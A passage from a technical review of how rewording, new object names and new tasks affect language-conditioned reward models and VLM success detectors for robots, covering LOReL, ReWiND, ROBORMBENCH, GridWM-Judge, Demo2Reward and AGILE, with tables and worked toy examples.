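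At test time, the robot chose its movements with the planner described earlier. The original commands for the six tasks were phrases like "move black mug right", so even "push black mug right" counted as a new wording. Nair and colleagues replaced the verb, the noun or both. They also asked nine volunteers to rephrase each command creatively, and drew one of these versions at random for each attempt. For comparison, they trained the same architecture from scratch on the reward data alone.

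Each success rate below is an average over three training runs, with 100 attempts per task in each run. The standard errors range from 1 to 4 percentage points. The share retained is each rate divided by the same model's rate on the original commands.

| Commands | Pretrained encoder | Share retained | Trained from scratch | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("turn faucet left") | 56% | | 40% | |
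| Unseen verb ("rotate faucet left") | 51% | 91% | 33% | 83% |
| Unseen noun ("turn tap left") | 51% | 91% | 39% | 98% |
| Unseen verb and noun ("rotate tap left") | 47% | 84% | 17% | 43% |
| Volunteers' wording ("spin nozzle left") | 46% | 82% | 21% | 53% |

The model trained from scratch is already 16 points worse on the original commands, which contain no new words, so rewording can't explain all of the 25-point gap on the volunteers' commands. A fairer comparison is the share of its original success rate that the robot kept on the volunteers' commands. This was 82% with the pretrained encoder and 53% without it, which is still a large difference.

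The weak result on the original commands also casts doubt on the comparison, because DistilBERT is a large network to train from scratch on a few stock phrases. A small encoder with one vector per word might have learned the original commands better, though it would have had the same trouble with "nozzle".

In the row for unseen nouns, the model trained from scratch lost almost nothing, probably because four of the six commands identify the task without the noun. In "turn tap left", the known words "turn" and "left" are enough, because only the faucet turns. "Open" and "close" are enough in "open container" and "close container", because only the drawer opens and closes. Replacing the verb removes more information, since "shut drawer" and "pull drawer" contain no known word that distinguishes closing from opening. When both the noun and the verb are new, the direction is at most the only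 known word left, and success falls to 17%. The rows with one new word therefore partly measure how redundant the commands are, and the last two rows are better evidence about synonyms.

Even the volunteers' commands vary in how much they differ from the originals. Some are substantially reworded, such as "twirl valve right" and "unclose the cabinet". But one volunteer reworded "move black mug right" as "Move black mug right", which is the same command to LOReL because its version of DistilBERT ignores capital letters. Another command, "push the white mug down and left", isn't a paraphrase of "move white mug down" because it adds a second direction.

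All these figures measure task success, not reward accuracy. The planner uses the score only to rank predicted outcomes, so a rewording that halved every score would not change the ranking or, on average, the success rate. But it would make a success detector with a fixed threshold start rejecting successful attempts. The table is therefore evidence that rewording mostly preserves the order of good and bad outcomes, but not that it preserves their scores.

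Some attempts also succeed by luck, because an attempt counts as a success if the object moves far enough in the right direction at any point. If, say, 10% of attempts succeeded by accident under any command, subtracting them would change the retained shares for the volunteers' commands to 78% and 37%. The advantage of pretraining would then be larger than it appears in the table.

The small standard errors can give a false sense of precision. They describe variation between training runs and would hardly change if the researchers had picked other words. Each of the three substitution rows is based on six commands, and total failure on one command could lower the average by about nine points. Six tasks at one simulated table and nine volunteers are enough to show a big effect of pretraining, but the exact figures shouldn't be expected to hold for other vocabularies.

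Nair and colleagues also tried two longer commands on the real robot, for which crowd workers had written the training instructions. "Open the small black and white drawer on the left fully" succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, against 9 of 10 for "open the left drawer". "Push the small gray stapler around on top of the black desk" succeeded in 5 of 10, the same as "move the stapler". With only ten attempts per command, the difference between 7 and 9 could be chance. The longer commands also keep the key words "left", "drawer" and "stapler", so they are a better test of whether extra words confuse the model than of whether it can match synonyms. The paper counted a drawer as open at one inch, which is less than "fully" open. It did not test a version without pretraining on the real robot.

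### Several wordings for each training task

DistilBERT isn't directly trained to give sentences with the same meaning similar vectors. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) compared the similarity of BERT's sentence vectors with human similarity ratings on seven datasets. The mean rank correlation was 0.55 when each sentence's vector was the average of its word vectors, and 0.29 when it was BERT's own summary vector. Further training on labelled sentence pairs raised the correlation to 0.75.

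ReWiND uses an encoder of this further-trained kind, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, which is small and outputs 384 numbers. Zhang and colleagues kept it frozen and used a language model to write more instructions for each task in their own demonstrations. The main text lists five to ten per task, but the appendix lists four in simulation and nine on the real robot. Each time they sampled one of these demonstrations in training, they paired it with a randomly chosen instruction for its task and kept the progress target the same. They did not add instructions to the much larger public dataset because its instructions were already diverse.

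Generated paraphrases address rewording more directly than LOReL's random noise, which makes the score stable under small shifts of the command's vector in all directions. Training on paraphrases makes the score stable under shifts like those that real rewordings cause, in both direction and size.

To test the result, Zhang and colleagues used 17 simulated tasks that were not in the training demonstrations. They wrote three extra instructions for each task by hand, such as "shut the door" for "close the door", and scored one successful video of the task under all four instructions. The main measure is VOC, the rank correlation between score and time from the previous section, averaged over the instructions. The second is the variance of VOC across the wordings. The full model had an average VOC of 0.74 and a variance of 0.04.

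The paper also reports results with components removed or added. In the table below, the first column of figures uses only the original command and five videos per task. The last column gives a rank correlation for ordering failed, nearly successful and successful attempts.

| Version of ReWiND | Original command | Four wordings | Variance | Ordering of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
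| Without generated instructions | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| Without the public robot data | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Without the project's own demonstrations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| With a position marker on every frame | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.71 |

Generated instructions clearly help. Without them, the average over four wordings falls from 0.74 to 0.52, though part of that is a general decline, since the score on original commands drops too. Comparing the first two columns within each row roughly isolates the effect of wording, although the columns use different numbers of videos. From the original command to the four wordings, the score falls by 0.05 for the full model and by 0.14 for the version without generated instructions. The public data, with their varied instructions, seem to help in the same way.

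ReWiND's variance of 0.04, which Zhang and colleagues describe as near zero, corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.2 around an average correlation of 0.74, so some rewordings must change the correlation noticeably. Low variance also doesn't make a reward model useful. RoboCLIP, which compares a video with the text using a pretrained video-language model, had a variance of 0.00 and an average correlation of 0.00, so its scores had no relation to progress under any wording. Video-Language Critic, a model trained to score later frames higher, had a variance of 0.00 and a respectable average correlation of 0.60, so on this measure alone it is steadier than ReWiND.

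The last two rows of the table show a bigger problem with the test. Both versions beat the full model on the four wordings but are worse at telling failed attempts from successful ones. The version with a position marker on every frame can partly infer progress from a frame's position in the video, regardless of the instruction. Because every video in the wording test shows a success, a model that pays less attention to the instruction can appear more robust to rewording. A better test would score failed attempts, and attempts at other tasks, under the same four wordings.

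Like LOReL's planner, the rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so a paraphrase that halved every score in the video would leave it unchanged. Changes in score size matter more in ReWiND, where the policy learns from the raw score.

### Opposites with similar vectors

The same process that puts "cup" near "mug" also puts "open" near "close", because both verbs fit in "please ___ the drawer". *Embodying Pre-Trained Word Embeddings Through Robot Actions* (2021) gives the example of "fast" and "slowly", which get similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts, and warns that a robot could respond to unseen words in unexpected ways.

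Training on sentence pairs doesn't reliably teach encoders to distinguish a sentence from its opposite. In *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments and changed each in several small ways, such as replacing a verb or adjective with a synonym or antonym, or negating the sentence. They then used 60 encoders to measure how similar each new sentence was to the original. One group of encoders, which includes the one in ReWiND, had been trained on 1.17 billion varied sentence pairs. Most encoders in this group rated the negated sentence as closer to the original than the sentence with a synonym.

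Chiang and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Many of the pairs match questions with answers or titles with texts, and a sentence and its negation are about the same topic. Datasets that label contradictions made up just 0.24% of the total. Encoders trained mainly on paraphrase data, where contradictions have more weight, generally separated both negations and antonyms well. So ReWiND's encoder may not be the best of its kind for this purpose, and a related encoder of the same size, trained on paraphrases, was available.

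Robot commands seldom contain "not", but they often come in opposite pairs. *DROM* (Pomponi, Felici and colleagues, 2026) tests a robot with six skills, including opening and closing a drawer. The robot encodes each new command as a vector, using a six-layer relative of ReWiND's encoder, and chooses a skill by comparing that vector with those of example commands. It chose correctly for 86.2% of 600 test commands, but it mistook 13% of the commands to close the drawer for commands to open it. (The precision figures in the paper don't quite fit its confusion matrix, so the exact share is uncertain.) It less often confused commands about cubes with commands about drawers. The vectors evidently separate topics better than they separate actions on the same object.

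This system only selects a skill, and nothing in it learns from robot videos which differences between commands matter. A reward model also has a trained part, $h$, which can learn to respond strongly to a small difference between vectors. Language models may well encode the information $h$ needs to tell commands apart. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that overall similarity is a poor guide to whether two words are synonyms or antonyms, but that specific internal activations of the same models do encode the relation. Whether the single vector from a frozen encoder retains this information probably varies between encoders.

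Responding strongly to that difference loosens the limit that the inequality above places on how much a paraphrase can change the score. To score a closing drawer near 1 under "close drawer" and near 0 under "open drawer", $h$ must change by almost 1 between two commands that are a distance $d$ apart, so $K$ has to be at least about $1/d$. The inequality then allows a paraphrase at a distance $p$ from its original to change the score by as much as $p/d$. When the paraphrase is further from the original than the opposite command is, $p/d$ is more than 1 and the inequality no longer limits the score. The change in score then depends on the direction in which the paraphrase moves the vector.

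An invented example with vectors of only two numbers illustrates this. Let the second number carry the difference between opening and closing, while the first depends on irrelevant details of phrasing:

| Command | Vector |
|---|---|
| "open drawer" | (1.0, 0.2) |
| "close drawer" | (0.6, −0.2) |
| "shut the drawer" (new) | (1.0, −0.1) |

The new command, "shut the drawer", is 0.30 away from "open drawer" and 0.41 away from "close drawer", so choosing the nearest known command gives the wrong answer, as does drawing a straight boundary midway between the two. Suppose each task gets one more training command: "pull the drawer open" at (0.6, 0.2) and "push the drawer closed" at (1.0, −0.2). The first number no longer separates opening from closing, so the best boundary is where the second number is zero, and "shut the drawer" falls on the correct side. This is probably a large part of why generated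 instructions help. The model can learn from them which differences between vectors to ignore, provided that the training tasks also include the opposites it should tell apart.

Better encoders can reduce the problem. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that recent general-purpose encoders handle negation better than two older ones, and that larger models mostly do better than smaller ones. It also proposes giving different weights to the numbers in the vector, which doesn't require retraining the encoder. But if a reward model's training data include commands to open a drawer and none to close one, $h$ has no examples to teach it how much that difference should matter, even with a good encoder. The score for "close the drawer" is then likely to resemble the score for "open the drawer" because their vectors are similar.

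## Reworded commands and large vision-language models

Rewording a command can by itself turn the verdict of a reward model built on a large VLM from failure into success, according to a 2026 test. A much smaller test in 2024 had suggested that such models give the same score under any reasonable wording. One would expect that consistency because a large VLM seems to avoid the weaknesses of sentence vectors. It processes the words together with the images instead of first compressing the command into a single vector, and its training text contains many examples of "shut" and "close" used interchangeably.

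### An early test on one task

*Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection* (Luo, 2024) trained MiniGPT-4, an open VLM, to answer yes-or-no questions about images of a robot arm. The arm's task was to sweep a green cloth to the left side of a table. With 25 training trajectories, the model reached 95% balanced accuracy on new images. Luo then rephrased the question in eight ways, using synonyms and different sentence structures. A separate test altered the images with changes such as rotation, cropping and blurring.

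| Test | Balanced accuracy | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question and images | 95% | 2% | 8% |
| Reworded question | 94% | 0% | 12% |
| Altered images | 75% | 0% | 51% |

Luo concluded that the bottleneck was probably the vision side of the model rather than the language side. That may be right, but the test could hardly have exposed a problem with language. The success images came from the end of a trajectory and the failure images from earlier in a trajectory, and each was paired with the instruction for the task it showed. The detector could therefore tell success from failure without the instruction, and it would have looked perfectly robust to rewording even if it had ignored the words altogether.

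A detector's verdicts on individual images can also change even when its accuracy stays nearly the same. The detector rejected 8% of the successes under the original question and 12% under the reworded ones. The verdict therefore changed on between 4% of the successes, if the rejections overlapped completely, and 20%, if they didn't overlap at all.

### Identical behaviour, different verdicts

ROBORMBENCH, which Jeung and colleagues published in September 2026, measures such changes directly. It contains 2,390 real-robot trajectories with known progress and 21,673 paraphrases that the team verified, about nine per trajectory. There are three kinds of paraphrase. For the mug, a lexical rewrite might be "shove the black mug right", and a syntactic one "it's the black mug that you should push right". An action-goal rewrite presumably switches between the action and its result, as in "get the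 black mug further to the right".

The team found widespread, severe instability in both proprietary and open VLMs. Rewording the instruction could substantially change the predicted progress and could flip the verdict on identical behaviour between failure and success. The instability grew as the rewrites diverged from the original. Larger models and models that reasoned explicitly before giving a score were not reliably more stable. Dedicated reward models, trained on robot trajectories with scores tied to what happened in them, were substantially more stable.

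This is much stronger evidence than Luo's single task, and it contradicts the simple expectation about pretraining. Ordinary pretraining doesn't require a VLM to give a video the same score under two commands that mean the same thing, even though the VLM may well be able to identify them as equivalent when asked.

The result for explicit reasoning is perhaps the more surprising, since a model that spells out what the command requires could in principle derive the same requirements from every wording. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) report a related finding from testing 13 detectors on 2,197 robot attempts. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer that the attempt had succeeded. More reasoning effort didn't fix this, and the wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. If a model starts from a loose reading of the command or a mistaken view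 of the scene, further reasoning may just elaborate on it.

### When a changed score matters

Some changes in score are harmless. Suppose a paraphrase $\ell'$ shifts the score of every behaviour by the same amount $c$:

$$R(o,\ell') = R(o,\ell) + c \quad \text{for every behaviour } o.$$

A constant shift $c$ in the reward does not affect a planner like LOReL's, which only ranks outcomes. In reinforcement learning, the best policy also stays the same if all episodes have the same length, because the shift adds the same total to each. The best policy can change if an episode ends as soon as the task succeeds. With $c = 0.15$ at every step and no discounting, an agent that delays success by 30 steps collects an extra 4.5 from the shift alone.

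Here are some invented scores for three attempts at "push the black mug right", where success requires a movement of at least 2 cm:

| Attempt | Original command | Paraphrase A | Paraphrase B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mug moves 5 cm | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| The mug moves 1 cm | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| The arm misses the mug | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Paraphrase A lowers every score by 0.15, so their ranking doesn't change. An agent that learns from the raw scores still gets the most reward by pushing the mug the full distance. But a success detector that applies a threshold of 0.5 to these scores now rejects the full push, so the agent gets no reward for any of the three attempts.

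Paraphrase B changes the scores less on average than the other paraphrase, 0.11 against 0.15, but it does more harm. It ranks the 1 cm push above the 5 cm push, so an agent trained on the raw scores gets more reward for stopping short. With the threshold, both pushes earn the full reward, so the agent gains nothing by pushing further than 1 cm. Both paraphrases flip one verdict in three, so neither the flip rate nor the average change in score shows which one disrupts the ranking. A test of a graded reward should also check whether rewording changes the order of the attempts. For a yes-or-no reward, the test should report wrongly accepted failures separately from wrongly rejected successes.

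Even a uniform shift can produce wrong rankings when a research team compares scores across different wordings, for example to pick the best episodes from a dataset that many people have annotated. If paraphrase A lowered the scores by 0.25 instead of 0.15, a completed push with that annotation would score 0.37, lower than the 0.40 for a partial push with the original command.

### Verdicts that change, and verdicts that never do

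The GridWM-Judge benchmark tests VLM judges on a wider range of changes that shouldn't affect their verdicts. It uses a simulated grid world in which an agent collects keys, opens doors and walks to a goal, so the simulator can supply the correct verdict for every attempt. The first version, *GridWM-Judge*, covered 13 VLMs and found that harmless changes to the wording, the order of the evidence or the rendering could change their verdicts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed with a fuller study, *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, whose ten main models include GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have appeared since, so the exact figures may already be out of date.

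The wording test in this study puts a hopeful or doubtful sentence in front of the question, such as "The trajectory may contain a failure to complete the task goal," rather than paraphrasing the goal. In a small extension with 3D scenes, changing the framing lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 16 percentage points and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 12. Across the ten models, accuracy fell by an average of 6 points. A user who adds a remark about how the attempt probably went could therefore influence the reward, even if the command stays the same.

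The study also altered the images and the order in which the models received them. The table pools all ten models, with 1,080 matched pairs of answers for each change:

| Change | Wrong answers became right | Right answers became wrong | Change in accuracy | Answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild image noise | 75 | 59 | +1.5 points | 12.4% |
| Different colours, contrast or sharpness | 55 | 46 | +0.8 points | 9.4% |
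| Frames in reverse order | 92 | 136 | −4.1 points | 21.1% |

With image noise, accuracy rose slightly, but about one answer in eight changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These gains and losses mostly cancelled out, so a comparison of accuracies like Luo's can't show them. Some of the changes may not be due to the noise, since some models may vary a little when they receive the same input twice. When the researchers split the effects into 180 finer comparisons, none remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

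Changing the layout of the frames had a larger effect. The models received the same frames either as one composite image or as separate images, and 35.7% of the verdicts on successful attempts differed between the two layouts. The prompts were also worded differently and the runs were done on different dates, so the difference can't be attributed to layout alone.

Another experiment changed the form of the answer but kept the images the same. The models saw one successful attempt as a reference and then judged a second attempt at the same task. When GPT-5.4 had to give a structured rationale instead of only a verdict, it accepted 45% of the successful attempts, down from 83%, and rejected 88% of the failed ones, up from 54%. The share of matched pairs in which it judged both the success and the failure correctly rose only from 37% to 40%. Requiring a rationale seems mainly to have made the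 model stricter, much as paraphrase A did for the detector with a threshold.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, requesting a structured verdict without a rationale raised the share of fully correct pairs from 22% to 54%, while requesting one with a rationale raised it only to 37%. The form of the request can therefore greatly affect accuracy, but asking for more reasoning doesn't consistently improve it.

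Some models were stable only because they gave the same answer whatever the input. In a larger set of 432 matched pairs, Qwen3-32B accepted every success and every failure. In the first version of the benchmark, weaker models often fell back on one default answer, and models that were better at predicting the next frame did not necessarily give more stable verdicts. Under some changes, their verdicts were less stable. This may partly explain why larger models were not reliably more stable in ROBORMBENCH, since a small model that hardly responds to its input already gives stable verdicts.

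### Searching for a better wording

If the score depends on the wording, one can look for a wording that works well. This is the approach of Demo2Reward, a method that Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, propose for a frozen VLM. It needs three to ten demonstrations, with labels for when the task is complete. The method cuts each demonstration off at every possible frame, which gives a large set of finished and unfinished clips. The VLM judges these clips under the current instruction. A second VLM then receives some of the clips that the first one misjudged and proposes a better instruction $p$. The method keeps the proposal if it raises

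$$\hat{O}(p) = \text{TNR}(p) + 0.01 \cdot \text{TPR}(p),$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the model rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The small weight on the second term reflects a judgement that false rewards do more damage than missed ones, because the agent learns to repeat whatever earns them. Each search runs for 100 steps, and the method takes the best instruction from ten searches.

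In a simulated task where a robot arm has to pick up a can and put it in the right place, Qwen3-VL-8B, given the original instruction, accepted all the finished clips but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones. Under the best instruction, it accepted 68.8% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones. The objective rose from 0.749 to 1.007. Balanced accuracy fell from 87% to 84%, yet the policy trained with the new instruction succeeded more often. A search for the wording with the highest balanced accuracy would have ranked the original higher.

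An instruction that makes the model reject everything gets an objective of exactly 1, almost as good as the best instruction's. Gumbsch and colleagues found that a search rarely recovers after finding such an instruction, so they run several searches. The 68.8% and the zero come from the same clips that guided the search. The unfinished clips all come from demonstrations that went on to succeed, so the model could still misclassify new kinds of failure.

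Most of the improved instructions add visible criteria, for example that a mug must be "fully under the coffee machine", or tell the model which details to ignore, so they are not paraphrases. Some of the improvement therefore comes from defining success more precisely, which would help a human judge too. But one instruction describes a blue stick as red, apparently because of how the gripper and the stick look together in the images. A person would find no such object, but the instruction improves this VLM's rewards. Such an instruction probably suits only the model and camera used in the search, and correcting the wording could undo the benefit.

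The method also worked on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes of training, the policy's success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a success criterion the researchers defined by hand. This result comes from one task and three training runs. In simulation, repeated searches on two tasks produced different instructions that led to similar policy success, so there is apparently no single best wording, although some wordings are clearly better than others.

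### Averaging, equal scores and further training

A simpler remedy is to score the behaviour under $m$ paraphrases and take the mean:

$$\bar{R}(o,\ell) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} R(o,\ell_k).$$

For the invented scores above, the averages over the three wordings are 0.56 for the full push, 0.44 for the partial push and 0.16 for the miss. The ranking is correct again, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies all three outcomes correctly. If each wording adds an independent error of typical size $\sigma$, averaging over $m$ wordings reduces the error to $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, so nine paraphrases cut it to a third. They also require nine times as many queries to the model, which is a serious drawback if the agent needs a reward at every step.

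Averaging over paraphrases, or choosing better ones, can't remove an error that occurs under every wording. If the model fails to detect that the mug has moved, it will fail for both "push" and "shove". Such errors seem to be common. Zhang and colleagues tested models on 98 matched pairs from the grid world and related environments. When they replaced the images with written facts about the attempts, the share of pairs judged correctly rose from 47% to 77% for GPT-5.4 and from 60% to 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

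One can also rewrite each command into a standard form before the model receives it. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) does this for robot policies, which are also sensitive to phrasing, using rules such as saying "plate" rather than "dish". This should also work for reward models, although the best rules might differ.

If the model can still be trained, a penalty can push it towards equal scores. For a robot reward model with the usual loss $L(\theta)$, it could take the form

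$$L(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(R_\theta(o,\ell) - R_\theta(o,\ell'))^2\big],$$

where $\ell'$ is a paraphrase of $\ell$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. *reWordBench* tested training for equal scores on reward models that judge written answers. It roughly halved the loss of accuracy from rewording on one subset of the test. When the researchers used the resulting reward models to improve a language model, its answers won up to 59% of comparisons against answers from a language model trained with an ordinary reward model.

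The models in *reWordBench* take only text, and rewording can change the answer they judge. A robot reward model instead has to connect the words to a video that stays fixed. The penalty might work as well or better for robots, but the text results don't establish this. A model that gives everything the same score incurs no penalty, so the ordinary loss has to prevent that outcome, with examples in which a small change of wording does change the task. The penalty can also do harm if the training data contain false paraphrases. For example, treating "push the mug right" as equivalent to "push the black mug right" teaches the model to ignore the colour.

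Further training on robot trajectories is the remedy with the most direct support, because the dedicated models in ROBORMBENCH were stable. RoboReward (Lee et al.) and Robometer (Liang et al.) are models of this general type. Such training ties the score to the visible outcome across many differently worded instructions, so it plausibly teaches a model to give less weight to the phrasing than to what happened to the object. It could also teach the model to pay less attention to the instruction in general, which would produce the same stability.

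Dedicated models can be less accurate than general-purpose VLMs. In FailBench, all five detectors trained specifically to recognize robot failures did worse than every general-purpose VLM except the smallest. RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter version had a balanced accuracy of 62%, against 69% for a general model of the same size and family and 77% for the best model, Gemini 3 Flash. Two of the detectors answered "failure" almost regardless of the attempt, so rewording could hardly have changed their answers. A model can do well on ROBORMBENCH and poorly on FailBench because they test different things.

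All five specialists also did worse than the pretrained models they started from, so further training can make a model less accurate. A penalty for departing from the original model's answers might limit this loss. *RoboJev* (2026) adapts a pretrained VLM into an open judge and uses such a penalty for some of its training data.

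## New object names and new tasks

A paraphrase describes a task the reward model was trained on, but a command can also describe a new task. "Push the white mug right" only requires the model to recombine familiar words. "Push the teapot right" also requires it to connect a new word with an object, and "turn the black mug upside down" requires it to determine what counts as success.

In 2018, an agent trained on a learned reward handled recombined instructions almost perfectly. In 2023, one detector performed at chance on tasks with new words, and another did only slightly better. The best models of 2026 judge many new tasks well but still often don't account for which object the robot moved.

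### Recombining known words

The 2018 result comes from AGILE, a method that Bahdanau and colleagues tested in their five-by-five grid world, with red, blue and green blocks shaped like circles, triangles and squares. The agent can walk around, pick up a block and drop it elsewhere. Each instruction specifies a relation between two blocks, or between a block and the agent. For example, "put a red circle north of a blue square" means the circle must be in the cell immediately above the square.

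In AGILE, the reward model and the agent learn together. The positive examples are a fixed set of instructions paired with correct final states, and the negative examples are states the agent has recently reached. If the agent finds a wrong arrangement that earns a reward, it will tend to repeat it. The arrangement then appears among the negative examples, and the reward model learns to reject it. Early in training, the reward model accepted many wrong states. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that these easy rewards helped the agent get started, since it learned faster than a similar agent trained on the true reward.

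Bahdanau and colleagues first trained the reward model and the agent on all 990 instructions. The reward model agreed with a programmed reward up to 99.5% of the time, and the agent had a 99.5% success rate. The researchers then held out 10% of the instructions from both, and the agent did as well on those as on the rest. This tests only the agent's generalization, because the agent needs no reward at test time. The reward model's 99.5% accuracy comes from the run with all the instructions, so it doesn't measure generalization to new ones.

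The network's design also made recombination easier. It has a small module for each word and connects the modules according to the grammar of the instruction. For the red circle and the blue square, it computes

$$h = m_{\text{north}}\big(m_{\text{red}}(m_{\text{circle}}(s)),\; m_{\text{blue}}(m_{\text{square}}(s))\big),$$

where $s$ represents the image and each $m$ is the module for one word. A held-out instruction is therefore a new arrangement of modules that training has already adjusted. A more general network, which read the instruction as a plain sequence of words, reached 97.5% success with all instructions in training, but the held-out test used the version with modules.

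Many of the held-out goals were probably not new either. A red circle immediately north of a blue square is the same arrangement as a blue square immediately south of a red circle, and the grammar generates both instructions. Nearly every instruction has an equivalent like this. If Bahdanau and colleagues chose the held-out tenth at random, about 90% of the held-out instructions had their equivalent in training. The network still had to interpret a new combination of words, but usually for a goal the agent had already practised.

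Another experiment tested the reward model more directly, although with familiar instructions. Bahdanau and colleagues made all red squares immovable, which lowered the agent's success on instructions about red squares from 98% to 52%. They then trained the agent further under the new physics without updating the reward model, and success rose to 69.3%. The reward model was therefore still useful for training in conditions where the agent's learned behaviour often failed.

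### New words in a simulated household

The 2023 experiment by Du and colleagues used much more varied language. In their simulated house, one person gave another a task in ordinary words, such as "bring me the book from the living room", and trained agents later attempted such tasks. Du and colleagues trained two success detectors on 546,887 rated attempts. One was built for this environment and learned its text embeddings only from the training data. The other was Flamingo, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, whose vision layers were trained further while its language layers stayed frozen.

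The table gives balanced accuracy per episode on three test sets. Human raters would score about 88%, because they sometimes disagree with one another.

| What is new in the test | Purpose-built detector | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes only | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| The agents making the attempts | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| The agents and the tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

The first two test sets include rewordings of training tasks, and both detectors did well on them. Handling rewordings is therefore a separate ability from judging new tasks. The purpose-built detector probably learned to handle rewordings because many people had described similar tasks in their own words, but that experience didn't help it judge a new task.

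Some of the new tasks contained an unseen descriptor. For example, the training data included instructions to arrange objects in an arc or a triangle, but never in a square. Other tasks named an unseen object or action. In an instruction to hit a candle with a particular pillow, "hit" was the new word. Du and colleagues don't report separate scores for these groups, so it is unclear whether new objects or new actions were harder. Most of the words in the candle example are familiar, which suggests that one unknown word can be enough to make a detector fail.

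Flamingo's 9.4-point advantage supports the idea that pretraining provides some of the missing knowledge. But without further training, its accuracy was close to chance even in this house, so it needed both pretraining and further training. Its accuracy after that training, 59.3%, was only about a quarter of the way from chance to human accuracy. If a detector accepted 59.3% of successes and rejected 59.3% of failures, and one attempt in ten succeeded, only 14% of the attempts it accepted would be real successes. If both rates were 85%, the share would be 39%.

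The same model had similar trouble with first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. After further training, its balanced accuracy was 99% on the training videos and 62% on held-out ones. In a separate experiment with gears, it did much better on familiar tasks seen from a new camera view.

### How matching text to images helps with new objects

A reward model can recognize an object that never appeared in its reward training if pretraining has already connected the object's name with its appearance. For example, CLIP similarity can serve as a reward for collecting a blue gem even if the robot or game data contain no blue gems. LOReL's "dark cup," by contrast, was only a new name for a known object.

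*Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2023) tests an agent on a new object in CoinRun, a platform game. In the demonstrations, the agent collects a yellow coin, which is always at the far right of the level. In the test, the target is a blue gem in a random position, and the instruction is "The goal is to collect the blue gem."

The method trains a policy by imitation and uses the reward as an extra input. It first labels every frame of the demonstrations with the CLIP similarity $r_t$ between the image and the instruction, and then computes the total still to come:

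$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} r_i.$$

The policy learns to predict the expert's action from an image and $R_t$. During testing, it starts with a target total reward and subtracts each new reward. The policy never receives the instruction, so the words "blue gem" can affect its behaviour only through the reward.

This agent scored 77.1% with a frozen CLIP and 79.1% with a CLIP model trained further on the coin demonstrations. A policy that received the instruction directly scored 64.0%. Each score is a success rate divided by that of an expert trained in the test levels, so the scores don't measure the accuracy of the reward.

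The comparison policy's 64.0% suggests that an agent can often get the gem without identifying it, perhaps by running into it on the way to the right. The new object also doesn't seem to have made the game harder. With the familiar coin in random positions, the agent with a frozen CLIP scored only 63.3%, though relative to a different expert. The reward clearly helped the agent, but it is less clear how much recognizing a gem contributed. Running the agent in the same levels with the old coin instruction would have shown how much the new words helped.

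Choosing the right object mattered more in a maze test. Kim and colleagues trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then placed a yellow gem, a red diagonal line and a red straight line in the maze and asked for the red diagonal line. The agent succeeded 33.3% of the time with a frozen CLIP and 38.4% with further training, compared with 21.2% for the comparison policy. An agent that always reached one of the three objects at random would succeed a third of the time. The reward helped here too, but it didn't reliably lead the agent to the right object.

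### Separating what an object is from where it must go

A more basic weakness of CLIP similarity for manipulation is that it captures which objects are in an image much better than how they are arranged. *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* (Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell, 2022) gives an example with the goal "yellow object close to a blue object". The similarity rose as the blue object approached the yellow one but dropped in the image where they were closest, so an agent rewarded this way would have a reason to stop early.

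Their solution uses CLIP only to find the objects. For each object name, the method computes a heat map of the parts of the image that most affect CLIP's match with that name, and takes the hottest point as the object's position. Handwritten rules then decide which spatial relations hold. For example, object 1 is on top of object 2 if

$$|x_1 - x_2| < \epsilon_1 \quad \text{and} \quad y_2 < y_1 < y_2 + \epsilon_2,$$

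where $x$ and $y$ are the horizontal and vertical positions in the image from the front camera, and the two $\epsilon$ values are small distances. "In front of" needs a second camera at the side.

The method uses these rules to caption images of random arm movements without human labelling, with captions such as "red block on top of yellow block", and then trains a model like CLIP on the results. The reward is 1 if the current image matches the goal text better than the alternative texts, and 0 otherwise. On three simulated tasks (pushing two pucks together, stacking blocks and placing one block to the right of another), agents learned about as well from this reward as from one that used the true positions. A reward based on plain CLIP similarity failed on all three.

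Extending this approach to a new object name takes fairly little work. If CLIP can find a teapot in the image, the rule for "on the left of" applies to the teapot without any change. But the method needs the object names in advance to generate its captions. A new relation also requires a new rule. The existing rules don't cover an object's orientation or whether a door is closed, so the method can't handle "Turn the black mug upside down."

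Mahmoudieh and colleagues also tested an unseen colour, but on a policy rather than the reward model. They trained the policy on 18 tasks with red, green and yellow blocks, then replaced one block in each task with a blue one. The average reward, which is the number of time steps spent in the correct final state, fell from 29.9 to 22.4. A policy that received no instructions scored 14.8 on the blue tasks, so the instructions helped, but some success came from moving blocks without knowing the goal.

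### New manipulation tasks

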